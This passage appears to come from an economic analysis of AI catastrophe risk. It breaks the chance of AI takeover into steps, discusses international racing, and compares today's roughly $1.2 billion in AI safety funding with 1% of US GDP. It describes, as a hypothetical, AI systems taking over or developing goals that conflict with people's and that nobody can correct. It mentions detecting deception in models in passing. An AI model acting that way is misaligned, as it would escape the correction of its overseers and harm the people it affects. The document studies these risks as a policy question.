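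Breaking the probability into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but each step is still a guess. Growiec and Prettner use four: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals conflict with people's, or its goals are good at first but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If every step has a 50% chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 19%

Replacing each 50% with 30% cuts the total to under 5%. A person could easily be unsure whether a step should be 30% or 50%, and so be unsure of the result by a factor of four.

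The effect of extra spending is even less certain. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. In his scenario, safety researchers need at least 17 months to make the most advanced model safe enough to meet a limit on monthly risk, even if they use all of a developer's computing power. Development can last at most 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the researchers need at least 34 months, so they can't meet the risk limit before the rival catches up.

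Jones sets the effect of spending by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve. No government is considering spending that much, and the answer may be of little use in estimating what the next billion dollars would achieve. The first projects could be much more effective than average, because funders would choose the most promising ones. They could also achieve little if progress depends on scarce researchers or on experiments with models that don't exist yet.

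### When rivals don't slow down

A country that slows its own developers gives up growth but may reduce only part of the risk. Suppose the total risk is 1%, with half coming from American developers and half from others who won't slow down. A one-year American delay still has to lower the total by 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile. That requires cutting the American half by 17%, whereas an agreement that covered everyone would need to cut the total by only 8.5%. If the delay puts a less careful developer in the lead, the total could rise.

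Competition can also lead companies to take risks that aren't in their own interest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. The economists find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances. A subsidy for safety research might not change the firms' reason for racing.

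Conflicting interests between countries are a serious problem for the argument that wealth will bring safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. In the models, a single planner decides how much safety to buy for everyone, but real governments can hope that another country will pay. A ministerial lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) similarly argues that governments are likely to spend too little on safety because much of the benefit goes to other countries and future generations.

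Competition from rivals weakens the case for a delay more than the case for safety research. If a laboratory publishes a better way to detect deception in models, developers in every country can use it. A delay protects people only while it lasts, unless someone uses the time to make the next model safer.

### 1% of GDP compared with today's funding

One per cent of American GDP is now over $310 billion a year. Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety funding, but *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 survey of donors, covers several of the larger public amounts. The table adds the earlier estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing power for safety research.

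| Source | Estimate for 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $354 million | Increase in its published total from January to June, doubled |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | Its plans for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Its plans for the year |
| Anthropic, safety computing power | $712 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| Total | About $1.2 billion | |

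The total leaves out the largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), as well as government institutes, other AI developers and the salaries of Anthropic's safety researchers. It could also count some donations twice, because Longview directs other people's money. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, another funder plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, but that figure covers all its causes.

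Current funding of $1.2 billion is about 0.004% of American GDP. $310 billion is about 260 times as much, and would still be 62 times as much if the missing items brought the current total to $5 billion. Donors already give much more than they used to. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, half of what Macroscopic alone plans to give this year.

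Safety researchers couldn't put 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, to good use next year. That would pay for 775,000 researchers at $400,000 each. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since then, but training hundreds of thousands of researchers would take many years. More of the money could go to computing power, but $310 billion is about 17 times what Anthropic spends in a year on all its computing and infrastructure. A sacrifice as large as 1% of GDP would probably have to come mostly from slower development or adoption of AI, just as most of the pandemic's cost came from lost economic activity.

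A smaller increase is easier to justify. An extra $3 billion a year for ten years would cost each of 340 million Americans about $88 in total:

$88 ÷ $10 million = 0.0009%

Spending $30 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 110,000. Someone who put the risk at 0.38% would need to believe that the money could remove about 1/400 of it, while someone who put the risk at 5% would need to believe that it could remove slightly less than 1/5,000. Funders could increase spending in $30 billion steps and check after each one whether researchers were still finding useful work.
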